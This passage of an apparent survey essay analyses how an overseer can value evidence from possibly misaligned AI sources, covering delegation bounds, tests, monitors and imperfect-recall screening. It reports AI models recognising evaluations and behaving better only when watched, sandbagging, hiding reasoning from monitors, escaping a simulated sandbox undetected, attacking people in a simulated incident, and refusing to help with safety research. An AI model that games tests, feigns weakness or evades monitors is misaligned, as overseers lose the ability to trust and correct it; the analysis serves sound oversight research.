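For an overseer who would otherwise hold back all code, the corresponding design would give the AI evidence that can prove some code safe but can't identify the worst code. A misaligned AI could still ship code that hasn't been proven safe, but it couldn't deliberately pick the code most likely to be flawed.

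### Which groups to delegate first

A designer should rely on the AI first in groups where the decision is closest without it, which with these payoffs means success rates near 50%. If the rate is 49%, the designer can raise the lower bound almost to 49%, so even a misaligned AI can only treat patients who are nearly as likely to benefit as not. In a group with a rate of 10%, the lower bound can't exceed 10%, so a misaligned AI can always find patients who lose 0.8 each on average, compared with a gain of at most 1 for each patient an aligned AI treats.

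Fudenberg and Liang use three age groups as an example. Their payoff formulas give these limits:

| Age group | Success rate | Limit on best-case gain per unit of worst-case loss | Ignore the AI when the worst case has a weight of at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 4/9 | 9 | 0.90 |
| 40–75 | 7/10 | 2.5 | 0.71 |
| Over 75 | 1/10 | 1.25 | 0.56 |

As the designer becomes more cautious, the AI loses the authority to decide for the oldest group first and the youngest last. The designer needs only each group's success rate to find this order. If a wrong treatment did more harm than a right one did good, the point of indifference would move away from 50% and the order could change.

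The best case assumes both that the AI is aligned and that the data turn out to be informative. If the data are useless, a fixed quota for treatment can force an aligned AI to do harm. In the oldest group, unrestricted inputs and a quota of 10% give a best case of +0.1 and a worst case of −0.1. An aligned AI with useless data would have to fill the quota at random, which would give −0.08. A cap of 10% would instead let it treat no one, without lowering the worst case.

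### Better inputs and worse outcomes

Suppose the same AI could be given either T's information, with posteriors of 0.3 or 0.7, or honest S's, with posteriors of 0.05 or 0.95. Suppose also that half of all code is safe, the loss from shipping flawed code is 1, and the AI must ship half of the code. The payoff then ranges from −0.20 to +0.20 with T's information and from −0.45 to +0.45 with S's. The best cases equal the values of T and honest S to an overseer who consults them. Better information raises the best case and lowers the worst, so a designer who gave the worst case more than half the weight would prefer to give the AI T's information rather than S's, and would prefer even more to give it none.

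Better information doesn't always worsen the worst case, however. In the table of bounds for the 50% group, inputs that reach the bounds in each row Blackwell-dominate those in the row above. The best case rises with each row, but the worst case first improves from −0.200 to −0.114 and then falls to −0.500. Blackwell's order ranks inputs by their value to someone who uses them well. If an AI of unknown alignment will use them, the designer also needs to know whether the extra information mainly helps to find the right cases or the wrong ones.

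The designer must also get the bounds right. Suppose the designer believes that the bounds in the 50% group are 0.3 and 1 and has the AI treat 2/7 of the patients, but the AI can use the same records to identify everyone who won't benefit. The worst case is then −0.286 instead of −0.114. Fudenberg and Liang let the designer choose any bounds and leave open how to derive them from real data. It may be hard to establish a limit on what a capable AI can learn from free-text notes or source code.

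## When more information makes the overseer worse off

Better inputs can make a misaligned AI more harmful, but under standard assumptions, better information from an honest source does not make an overseer worse off in expectation. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected payoff of someone who decides alone, updates by Bayes' rule and then takes the best action. His result is the special case of Blackwell's theorem in which the worse source is no source.

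Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, set out the proof in a few lines. Let f(j, k) be the probability of evidence k times the expected payoff of action j given that evidence. Someone who decides without the evidence has to choose one action for every k, and someone who waits can choose a different action for each k. The theorem is the inequality

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k),

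which holds because the person who waits could always pick the same action every time. In their example, a coin toss selects one of two urns, one with ten black marbles and the other with ten white. A bet on black wins 3 or loses 1. Betting without knowing the urn is worth 1 on average. Someone who learns which urn it is bets only half the time and averages 1.5.

Evidence is free in Good's sense if learning it leaves the payoffs of the available actions unchanged. Learning the murderer's name before reading a mystery novel is not free, because it makes the novel less enjoyable to read. Good's theorem has other conditions, and Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unqualified conclusion "clearly false". *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists several ways the conclusion fails, including imprecise probabilities, other people's responses to the information, and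 actions that change how likely the states are. An overseer may also have to spend resources on further checks, or may misread the report. In each of these cases, even an honest source can do harm.

### Advice that stops the overseer from checking

People often investigate further after receiving advice, and the advice affects how much they investigate. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, model a person who updates correctly on an AI's advice, decides how much more evidence to gather at a cost, and then acts. They distinguish *decision quality*, the expected payoff of the final action, from the net payoff, which subtracts the cost of gathering evidence.

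In the main example, 10% of patients have a severe illness, 30% have a mild one, and 60% have a condition that makes treatment harmful. Treatment has a payoff of 3, 1 and −3 respectively, and no treatment has a payoff of 0. The doctor chooses how thoroughly to investigate, and the expected reduction in entropy is subtracted from the payoff. Without advice, the doctor investigates and treats 86% of the severe cases, 44% of the mild ones and about 1% of the patients whom treatment harms.

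An AI then identifies every severe case without error, and the doctor treats those patients at once. Among the rest, only a third would benefit, and only slightly, so investigating them is no longer worth the effort and the doctor treats none of them. Decisions about severe and harmful cases improve by 0.07 in total, but leaving the mild cases untreated loses 0.13. The last column below adds a calculation for a doctor who runs the original investigation on everyone the AI does not identify as severe.

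| | No advice | Advice | Advice, with the original investigation of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision quality | 0.364 | 0.300 | 0.407 |
| Cost of investigating | 0.244 | 0 | 0.141 |
| Net payoff | 0.120 | 0.300 | 0.266 |

The doctor does best by stopping, but the patients do worse than they did without the AI. A hospital that cares mainly about the patients would want to require the investigation. Chen and colleagues recommend that anyone auditing an AI system record follow-up tests and verification as well as final decisions.

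The loss can be larger when there is a safe option. In another of their examples, a person chooses between a safe action that always yields 3 and two risky ones. Each risky action yields 6 in the state it suits, −12 in the state that suits the other, and 1 in a third, less likely state. Without advice, the person investigates thoroughly and always takes one of the risky actions, and decision quality is 5.36. With advice, the person receives one of two messages from the AI. One makes a particular risky action look 94% likely to be right, and the other is inconclusive. After the inconclusive message the person mostly chooses the safe action, and decision quality falls to 4.42. Net payoff still rises by 0.59, because the person spends 1.53 less on investigating.

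This advice is honest and removes about a fifth of the uncertainty. If the AI sometimes revealed the state outright and otherwise sent its usual message, decision quality would rise linearly with the probability of revealing the state, reaching 5.72 at full information. But quality would return to 5.36 only when the AI revealed the state 72% of the time. Chen and colleagues prove that whenever some advice lowers decision quality, there is a path of steadily more informative advice, in Blackwell's sense, along which quality first falls and then rises.

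In their model, advice never lowers the quality of a decision with two states, whatever the actions and payoffs, if the cost of investigating is the expected reduction in some concave measure of uncertainty, such as entropy. Advice can change how likely the overseer thinks each state is, but it can't redirect the investigation to a different distinction, because there is only one distinction to investigate.

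The result protects an overseer who only needs to know whether code is safe or flawed, but it depends on that form of cost. Reviews often have a flat price instead. Suppose shipping flawed code brings a loss of 1, and honest S, the strong reviewer that is right 95% of the time, charges 0.30 per review. S is worth 0.45, so the overseer buys the review. If T, a weak but trusted reviewer that is right 70% of the time, first gives its opinion for free, S adds only 0.25, which is less than its price, so the overseer no longer buys the review. Decision quality drops from 0.45 to 0.20, while the net payoff rises from 0.15 to 0.20.

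With a flat price, advice can't lower the net payoff, since the overseer could ignore it and buy the same review as before. Chen and colleagues prove the same for entropy costs. With a quadratic measure of uncertainty, however, they give an example in which advice lowers decision quality from 1.11 to 0.86 and the net payoff from 0.63 to 0.50. Although nobody charges for the advice, it isn't free in Good's sense, because it changes the cost of later evidence. The investigation that the person would have chosen without advice costs 0.48 from the original beliefs, but 0.66 on average from the beliefs that the advice produces.

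### Better sources and faulty updating

An overseer who misreads reports can lose by consulting an honest source. Suppose T reports "clean" in the original shipping decision, where shipping flawed code costs 3. The code is then 70% likely to be safe, so the overseer should hold. An overseer who over-trusts T puts the probability at 80% and ships, for an average payoff of 0.5 × (0.7 − 3 × 0.3) = −0.10, whereas ignoring T would yield 0. For any given amount, there is some decision in which an overseer who overreacts to evidence loses more than that amount.

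Under-trust is a milder mistake. An overseer whose belief moves only part of the way from the prior to the correct posterior may miss an opportunity, but on average does no worse than with no evidence. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, credits this finding to Morris and Shin (1997) and Braghieri (2023), and asks the harder question of whether more information is also better than less.

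A more informative source need not be better, even for an overseer who under-trusts. In Whitmeyer's example, rescaled to the shipping decision with a loss of 1.5, the overseer needs to be 60% sure of safety before shipping, and her belief moves only halfway from the prior of 50% to the correct posterior. A detailed source has three possible reports, and a coarse source combines the two more favourable ones into one.

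| Source | Correct probability of safety | How often | Overseer's belief | Action | Contribution to average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 0 | 1/3 | 0.25 | Hold | 0 |
| Detailed | 0.625 | 1/3 | 0.56 | Hold | 0 |
| Detailed | 0.875 | 1/3 | 0.69 | Ship | 0.23 |
| Coarse | 0 | 1/3 | 0.25 | Hold | 0 |
| Coarse | 0.75 | 2/3 | 0.63 | Ship | 0.25 |

The detailed source dominates the coarse one, and a Bayesian would get 0.25 from either. The under-trusting overseer gets only 0.23 from the detailed source, because the middle report justifies shipping but doesn't change the overseer's beliefs enough for them to ship.

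Whitmeyer's main theorem covers rules that systematically distort beliefs, meaning that the person's belief depends only on the correct posterior and not on which source produced it. Bayes' rule is the only one of these under which a better source is never worse in any decision and is strictly better in at least one. The same holds for two broader classes of rules, provided that the person keeps the prior when a source is uninformative. Whitmeyer evaluates each action using the correct probabilities, as an outside observer would, and not the person's distorted beliefs.

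When there are two states, only one other kind of rule ensures that the overseer never loses when an honest source improves, though some improvements bring no gain. This rule clips extreme beliefs, just as Dworczak and Smolin's overseer clips extreme reports from a possibly misaligned source. With three or more states, any fixed distortion that affects beliefs giving every state some probability makes a worse source preferable in some decision, unless the overseer holds the same belief regardless of the evidence. An overseer can therefore lose from an upgrade if they keep clipping reports about several kinds of flaw after the source has turned out to be honest.

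Whitmeyer also constructs a rule outside these classes that differs from Bayes' rule but still lets a person who follows it always gain from better information. The rule clips beliefs less as the source becomes more informative. A person following it would have to adjust the clipping limits precisely for each source, so it describes ordinary misjudgement poorly.

Chen and colleagues cite experiments on people who rely too much on AI and on people who avoid algorithms after seeing them err. A more accurate AI may still leave the first group worse off than no AI if its reports lead them to act too confidently. The second group will usually gain something from an honest AI, but may gain less from a detailed confidence score than from a plain recommendation. In the table, combining two reports into one recovered the entire loss. An institution choosing an AI for its staff should therefore compare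 the decisions the staff make with each system.

### Evidence without a single prior

An overseer may have several defensible priors and no grounds for choosing among them, and so work with a set of probabilities. Evidence can then make the overseer less certain, whatever the evidence turns out to be.

Bradley and Steele illustrate this with a second pair of urns, whose numbers also fit a code review. Two teams each write half of the code. The overseer knows that exactly half of all the code is safe, but has no idea how the safe code is divided between the teams. Shipping safe code gains 3 and shipping flawed code loses 1. Without further evidence, a piece of code has a 50% chance of being safe, so shipping it has an expected value of 1.

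An honest source now offers to name the team that wrote a given piece of code. Whichever team it names, the overseer's probability that the code is safe could then be anything from 0 to 1, and the expected payoff from shipping could be anything from −1 to 3. This effect is called *dilation*, and *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) points out that it conflicts with Good's result.

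Whether the overseer should refuse the evidence depends on the decision rule. A cautious overseer might use *gamma-maximin*, which picks the action with the highest minimum expected payoff across the probabilities in the set. After hearing the team's name, this overseer would hold the code and get 0. Foreseeing this, the overseer would accept a loss of up to 1 to avoid hearing the name.

The rule leads to this result because the worst case changes with the report. Whichever team the source names, the overseer fears that all of that team's code is flawed. The fear can't be right about both teams, since half of all code is safe. An overseer who decided in advance to ship the code of whichever team the source named would be guaranteed an expected payoff of 1.

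Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, calculates the value of information this way. The decision-maker chooses a complete plan before the report arrives, judging each plan as a whole by its worst case. Ignoring the report is one of the available plans, so the information can't have negative value under this calculation. Refusing the evidence therefore makes sense for a gamma-maximin overseer only if a later self, a colleague or a committee would abandon the plan after seeing the report.

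Bradley and Steele reply by questioning gamma-maximin. They prefer a more permissive rule, which excludes an action only if some alternative has a higher expected payoff under every probability in the set. By Good's theorem, learning has at least as high an expected payoff as not learning under each of those probabilities, provided the agent then takes the actions that are best under that probability. The permissive rule still allows those actions after the report, so it never requires anyone to refuse free evidence. It may permit them to refuse, or even to pay to avoid the evidence, but Bradley and Steele argue that no plausible rule for imprecise probabilities can do better.

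*Trust the Evidence* (Molinari 2023) defends imprecise probabilities differently, by extending total trust to sets of probabilities. It shows that people with imprecise beliefs still defer to their better-informed selves. Such deference is a weaker form of valuing evidence, because these people may still be allowed to pay to avoid it. For an overseer committed to worst-case reasoning, a more practical remedy is to commit to a response to each possible report before reading it.

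### When other people respond

Information can also lose its value because an opponent has it too. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) describes a treasure hidden in one of two equally likely places. A defender and an attacker each search one place at the same time. Whoever finds the treasure alone gets 1, and otherwise each gets 1/2.

Without advice, each player expects 1/2. If an AI privately tells the defender where the treasure is, the attacker still guesses right half the time. The defender gets half the treasure when the attacker guesses right and all of it otherwise, so the defender expects 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1 = 3/4. If the AI announces the location publicly, both players go there and the defender expects only 1/2 again. The AI is honest and has the same information in every case.

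Public advice can still help the defender if the AI selects what to reveal. In another of their games, there are four equally likely states. Only the defender can profit from knowing the state in two of them, and only the attacker can in the other two. If the AI always announces the state, the defender's payoff is 1/2, the same as with no advice. If it announces only the two states that help the defender and sends the same message in both of the others, the defender's payoff rises to 3/4. If the only possible states were the two that help the attacker, announcing them would reduce the defender's payoff from 1/2 to 0.

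These games are effectively zero-sum, because the two payoffs always add up to the same total. A version of Blackwell's ordering still holds for them. *Evaluating Information in Zero-Sum Games with Incomplete Information on Both Sides* confirms that each player gains from knowing more. A defender with extra information can ignore it and still guarantee the old payoff, even if the attacker knows the defender has it.

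Peski (2008), in *Comparison of information structures in zero-sum games*, found exactly when one arrangement of what both players know is at least as good for the defender as another in every zero-sum game. The condition is that adding noise to the defender's information in the first arrangement can produce the same result as adding noise to the attacker's information in the second. This is sufficient because noise in the defender's information never helps the defender, and noise in the attacker's never hurts the defender. The defender therefore does at least as well in the first arrangement as in the common result, and at least as well there as in the second. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2020), in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games*, study the comparison for more general, possibly infinite, sets of states and reports.

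In the treasure game, private advice passes Peski's test against no advice, but public advice does not. An overseer facing a hostile attacker can therefore rely on Blackwell's ordering when the attacker learns nothing new.

Outside zero-sum games, even private advice can hurt the person who receives it if others know about it. In a game by Mattsson and colleagues, the defender can guess which of two states is true or decline to guess. Without an AI, guessing is too risky, so the defender declines. The attacker then chooses the milder of two actions, and the defender gets 3. Suppose an AI that shares the defender's aims will privately reveal the state. The defender will now guess correctly, but the attacker foresees this and switches to the harsher action, so the defender gets 2. If the attacker had not known about the AI, the defender would have got 4.

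Public and verifiable advice can do more damage. Suppose a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who doesn't know which makes a minor attack, and the defender's payoff is 2. An AI that wants to help will prove the defender's strength whenever it can, which prevents any attack and raises the payoff to 3. But then the attacker infers weakness from silence and makes a major attack, which lowers the payoff to −10. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5. The defender would be better off if the AI could commit to staying silent, but once the AI knows that the defender is strong, it can help by speaking.

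Information can do harm even when no one in the game is hostile. Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that other people's responses to information can leave everyone worse off, and insurance is the standard example. Suppose two companies each have 100 and know that exactly one of them, with equal probability, has a software flaw that will cost it 64. Both are risk-averse and value an amount of money by its square root. If they agree in advance to share the loss, each ends up with 68. But if an honest reviewer publicly identifies the flawed software before they sign, the company with sound software refuses to share the loss, so one company ends up with 100 and the other with 36. Before the review, each company values this gamble the same as a certain 64. Each would therefore pay up to 4 to stop the reviewer from reporting before the contract is signed. Neither can protect itself by ignoring the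 report, because the other company will act on it.

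## What tests can show about an AI source

Every comparison so far assumed known error rates, and those involving an untrusted source also needed α, the probability that the source is aligned. An overseer has to estimate both. With enough examples of each state, the overseer can use tests to estimate an honest source's error rates. Tests provide much less information about α, because a misaligned source may behave in them exactly as an aligned one would.

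### Estimating the table of an honest source

Suppose that T, the weak but trusted reviewer, behaves the same way in tests as in use. The overseer runs it on code known to be flawed or sound and counts its reports of each kind. If T misses 30 of 100 flawed pieces, its estimated miss rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 21% to 39%. That interval includes 25%, the error rate below which T becomes useful in the original shipping decision, so testing T on a hundred flawed and a hundred sound pieces isn't enough to tell whether it is worth consulting.

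A stronger source may make no mistakes in the test at all. If its true miss rate is m, it gets through n flawed cases without a miss with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. This equals 5% when

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A source with a higher miss rate would have failed at least once in 95% of such tests, so the overseer can treat 3/n as an upper limit.

The number of test cases needed depends on the stakes. Suppose half of all code is safe, and S, the strong reviewer, raises a false alarm on 5% of safe code and misses a fraction m of flawed code. If shipping safe code gains 1 and shipping flawed code loses L, shipping after a clean report is worthwhile on average when m is below 0.95/L. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 8 flawed cases without a miss if L is 3, 94 if L is 30, and 945 if L is 300.

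Most of the uncertainty comes from rare states. If 1% of code is flawed, 1,000 randomly chosen reviews include only about 10 flawed pieces. Suppose S judges all 1,000 correctly. The upper bound on its overall error rate is then 0.3%, but the upper bound on its miss rate is 26%, because only about ten cases test it. If shipping flawed code loses 1,000 and S raises no false alarms, following S yields 0.99 − 10m per review, where m is the miss rate. That could be anywhere from −1.6 to 0.99. To be confident that it is positive, the overseer needs 29 flawed cases without a miss, or about 2,900 random reviews. Planting flaws is quicker, but planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones or those a malicious programmer has hidden.

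### Dominance that comes from chance

Estimated tables can also rank sources wrongly. If two reviewers are both exactly as good as T and each is tested on its own large set of cases, their estimated error rates will differ slightly, and one reviewer will appear to dominate the other about three times in four, by a normal approximation. If one reviewer's true accuracy is 74% and the other's is 70%, the weaker one will appear to dominate in roughly one test in six with 50 cases of each kind, and in about one in a hundred with 500 of each kind.

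These reversals do little harm because they mostly happen between nearly equal sources. The deficiency bound implies that choosing the 70% reviewer over the 74% one lowers the expected payoff by at most 4% of the range of payoffs.

Errors that the test was too small to catch can lead to much larger losses. Honest S misses 5% of flaws, so it has a 36% chance of catching every flaw in a test with 20 flawed cases. Its estimated table then shows no misses and few false alarms, and S appears to dominate E2, the source that flags all flawed code and half of safe code, although neither actually dominates the other. With a loss of 30, an overseer who believed the estimated table would ship on a clean report from S and average −0.275, whereas E2 is worth 0.25. Using the upper limit on S's miss rate, which is 14% after 20 cases without a miss, would have prevented the mistake.

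### A test that every source passes

Everything above assumes that the source behaves in use as it did in the test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) shows how much depends on this assumption. In one example, a company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and plans to use it 10,000 times. Before testing, the company thinks the assistant is as likely to be misaligned as aligned. If a misaligned assistant writes vulnerable code 1% of the time, in tests and in use alike, it passes every test with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰. So if the assistant passes every test, the odds that it is misaligned are less than 1 in 20,000.

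Now let λ be the probability that a misaligned source passes the whole test, and suppose an aligned one always does. By Bayes' rule,

α after a pass = α / (α + (1 − α)λ).

If a misaligned source passes whenever an aligned one would, λ is 1 and a pass does not change α. In Blackwell's terms, the test is an experiment in which the unknown state is whether the source is aligned, and it has no value when both rows of its table are the same. The number of test cases matters only through its effect on λ. For example, if α starts at 0.75, λ must be below about 0.86 for a pass to raise α above 0.78, the level that the original shipping decision requires.

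Uncertainty about whether the source can recognise tests has much the same effect. Suppose the coding assistant, if it is misaligned, has a 20% chance of recognising every test and behaving well throughout. The probability that it is misaligned is 0.2/1.2, or 17%, after 1,000 passes and still 17% after 100,000. More testing can rule out a misaligned source that doesn't recognise the tests, but it can't lower the probability of one that does.

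A source can behave this way without an elaborate scheme. Kovařík and colleagues mention the Volkswagen diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode. They also describe an experiment in which researchers tried to select against rapid replication in digital organisms by checking the replication rate during particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate quickly at all other times.

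A failed test is more informative than a passed one, but it proves misalignment only if an aligned source would never fail. When Mythos 5 attacked people outside its task in the simulated replications of the July 2026 incident, it often reasoned that its targets were part of the evaluation. Järviniemi and colleagues found its justifications for this invalid, and recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to believe it is in a simulation. Bayes' rule supports this recommendation if an aligned model would attack on such weak grounds less often than a misaligned one.

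### Where α comes from

If tests alone can't supply α, the overseer needs other evidence. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic judges it very unlikely that the models covered have severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown to the company. It bases this judgment on experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment, an examination of the training the models actually received, and an alignment assessment of the models themselves. One limitation it lists is that awareness of evaluations may be more common than it believes.

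A model that behaves well when observed can improve its test score but not the evidence about how it was made. That evidence is limited, however. Even if an overseer knew that ten earlier models from the same process were all aligned, the upper limit on the share of misaligned models from that process would be 26%, for the same reason as with the ten flawed cases above. Developers also change the process between models, so an α based on such evidence is a judgement.

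### Why a strong source can pass for a weak one

Tests of ability can also underestimate how much information a source has, because the source can garble its reports. S can match T's table exactly by reversing some of its reports at random, and no number of further reports would then tell the two apart, but T cannot imitate S. A score of 70% therefore shows that a source has at least enough information to earn that score, and it may have more.

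T's reports can establish only a lower limit on its ability. An overseer who trusts T because it seems too weak to deceive anyone needs an upper limit, so the reports can't justify that trust.

In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) develops the point for evaluators who can't see every difference themselves. He describes each agent by a *partition*, which groups together the inputs the agent can't tell apart. Suppose a piece of code is safe or has a memory error, a leaked password or a logic error, and the evaluator can't tell the last two apart. A model that distinguishes all four cases can treat those two as one and answer as the evaluator would. A partition is an experiment without noise, and one partition dominates another in Blackwell's sense exactly when it makes every distinction the other makes.

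Two results follow from this. Under *emulation from above*, a model that draws every distinction its evaluator draws can pass any test the evaluator can grade, provided each question has an acceptable answer. It can also appear to draw no distinctions beyond the evaluator's. Under *detection from below*, a model that can't tell two inputs apart must answer both the same way, so it fails at least once if the evaluator asks about both and no answer is acceptable for both.

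Mahran combines the two in an *echo test*. The evaluator sends an input and accepts any reply that it can't distinguish from that input. If every group of inputs that the evaluator can't tell apart contains a possible reply, a model can pass on every input if and only if it draws all the evaluator's distinctions. No other test that the evaluator can grade reveals more about which distinctions the model draws. Harder questions therefore don't let an evaluator test beyond its own limit, although an evaluator that draws finer distinctions can test further.

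Even a sharper evaluator can't detect a perfect imitation of a weaker model. Treating failures as suspicious may make matters worse. An evaluator that tries every input and takes any failure of the echo test as a sign of concealment will flag every honest model that misses one of the evaluator's distinctions, but no model that successfully poses as the evaluator's equal. Mahran recommends also testing any detector of concealment on honestly weak models to see how often it wrongly flags them.

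In this theory, an added monitor helps only if it separates two inputs that no existing monitor separates. Suppose one monitor separates safe code and memory errors from leaked passwords and logic errors, and another separates safe code and leaked passwords from memory errors and logic errors. Each sorts inputs into only two groups, but together they identify all four kinds. A third monitor that groups safe code with logic errors, and memory errors with leaked passwords, therefore adds nothing.

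Real monitors also make random mistakes, which the theory leaves out. In the earlier example, two reviewers like T with independent errors were worth 0.11 when used together, even though each was worth nothing alone and both were looking for the same thing. Mahran's criterion therefore suits consistent blind spots better than random mistakes.

The theory also assumes that a model carries no memory from one question to the next. Emulation from above guarantees only that a suitable way of answering exists. To use it, a model needs information about how the weaker model behaves and the ability to compute the same answers, and real models often don't meet these requirements. Mahran cites an experiment by Li and colleagues, who prompted models to underperform while a monitor read their reasoning. Among the attempts that lowered the score, the monitor approved 2–6% when the models had no information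 about it and 16–36% when they did, so it still caught most of them.

Detection from below is less useful in practice, because Mahran counts copying as a way of telling inputs apart. A language model that can repeat its prompt word for word passes the echo test without being competent at anything. The theory is therefore more useful as a warning against inferring that an ability is absent than as a method for finding missing abilities.

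### What current models do when they suspect a test

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes pre-release tests of whether other systems can catch a model that misbehaves. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties that make this detection possible are weakening, some faster than they expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures.

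One experiment measured the difficulty of mathematics problems that models could solve without writing down any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with at most about 6 minutes for models tested earlier. Another experiment tested whether models could leave specified content out of their written reasoning when told to. Recent models did this better than older ones, but had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were explicitly instructed to leave content out, the experiment doesn't measure how often they hide reasoning unprompted.

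In a third experiment, models were told to break out of a simulated *sandbox*, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These figures exclude refusals, which made up 64% of Mythos 5.2's runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all its runs. The Mythos 5.2 tested was a pre-release version with its safeguards off. When escape required the most complex actions, the monitor caught nearly all attempts.

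In a separate pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated. This is the figure that bears most directly on λ, but a model can consider the possibility without concluding that it is true or acting on it. How much the thought reveals about the model's situation also depends on how often the model has it in real use, which this figure does not measure. If that rate were also 96%, the thought would carry no information about whether the model was in a test. If it were 10%, a model that began with even odds and treated its own suspicion as evidence could be 91% sure that it was in a test.

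*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that its author calls very tentative. Models received a task with a tempting shortcut, with or without an opening line announcing that the environment measured agent behaviour. The line reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% of runs to 7%, and by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, from 57% to 53%. If runs are independent, a model with Fable 5.2's rates would have a 48% chance of not cheating in ten announced tests, but a less than 2% chance in ten unannounced ones. The announcement was blunt, however, and the result covers one environment.

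Anthropic has looked for the same effect inside Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a judge model linked internal readouts of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. An overseer needs both estimates to correct a test score for awareness.

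### Tests that the source cannot tell from use

A test can regain its value if the source can't tell whether it is in one. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) analyses an overseer who can erase the source's memory between episodes and make tests look the same as the real task. Game theorists call this *imperfect recall*. The source knows the rules but doesn't know whether it is acting for the first time or the last, or whether its action will have any effect.

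In their model, a misaligned source gains R if it takes the bad action in the real task, loses 1 if it takes the good action there, and gets 0 if the overseer never deploys it. Its actions in tests don't directly affect its payoff. If it knew which episodes were tests, it would behave well in all of them and badly in the real task. Because it can't tell, it has to take the good action with the same probability γ every time. A higher γ makes deployment more likely, but also makes the source more likely to miss its one chance to take the bad action in the real task.

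Suppose the overseer deploys only after N good results out of N. The source's expected payoff is then

γᴺ × [R(1 − γ) − γ],

which is highest at γ = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1). This simple rule is a special case of the deployment policies that Chen and colleagues allow. The misaligned source passes with probability γᴺ, which takes the place of λ in the earlier formula. Starting from α = 0.75, the results are:

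| Number of tests | Chance of passing if misaligned, R = 1 | α after a pass, R = 1 | Chance of passing if misaligned, R = 9 | α after a pass, R = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.996 | 0.24 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.0004 | 0.9999 | 0.13 | 0.96 |

Chen and colleagues call this *screening*. A source with more to gain from deployment is harder to screen out, but it also behaves better once deployed, an effect they call *disciplining*. With R = 9 and ten tests, a misaligned source that passes still takes the good action 82% of the time in the real task. If a good action is worth 1 to the overseer and a bad one is worth −3, deploying this source still yields 0.27 on average.

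With enough tests, screening can come as close to perfect as the overseer likes, even if the source gets imperfect clues about whether it is being tested or deployed. Screening doesn't require the overseer to commit to a deployment policy in advance, but getting the most out of disciplining does. If the source remembers its past, the overseer can instead choose the number of tests at random. This works only with commitment, because the overseer must sometimes deploy a source blindly and would otherwise have no reason to do so.

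Sobel's enemy could build a reputation by telling the truth until the large review arrived, because it knew which review that was. A source with imperfect recall can't tell the real large review from a test, as long as the tests include convincing copies of it. If some real opportunity is too distinctive to copy, a source can behave well everywhere else and misbehave only when that opportunity comes.

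To make its tests more realistic, UK AISI built a tool that simulates the environment in which a coding assistant works. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026*, models were only about as good as chance at telling the tool's transcripts from records of real use at UK AISI. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) describe the methods they used to check whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research. They confirmed no case of sabotage, though Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 often refused to take part.

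A realistic simulation removes only some of the clues that a source is being tested, because the task itself may be suspicious. Suppose all of the company's 1,000 tests offer an opportunity for sabotage, while only one in a thousand of its 10,000 real uses does. A source that meets such an opportunity can infer a 1,000/1,010, or 99%, probability that it is in a test, however realistic the simulation is. In the model of Chen and colleagues, this doesn't defeat screening, because the misaligned source cares only about the real task and has to act the same way in the tests as in the real task. A source that behaves well whenever a test is likely would pass the tests but miss most of its real opportunities for sabotage.

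### Looking inside the model

Reading a model's internal activations gives the overseer evidence that doesn't depend on what the model reports. Like other tests, though, it can reveal a difference but can't rule one out. If a *probe*, a tool that reads those activations, gives different readings for two inputs, the model represents them differently. But Mahran points out that when the readings are the same, the probe may have merged two representations that are distinct in the model. So a model may be aware that it is being tested even if a probe finds no sign of it.

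An overseer can also alter the model. Mahran discusses experiments by Tice and colleagues, who added random noise to models' weights. Models doing their best got worse as the noise increased, but models instructed to underperform got better at some noise levels, in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. The noise probably disrupted the underperformance before it disrupted the ability. This doesn't contradict the result on perfect imitation, which concerns an unchanged model. There is less evidence for underperformance that nobody had requested or trained. It comes from one model, Mistral Large, which found an incentive to do badly in a developer's note. Its score on 30 mathematics problems rose from 66.6% to 100% in two runs with added noise.

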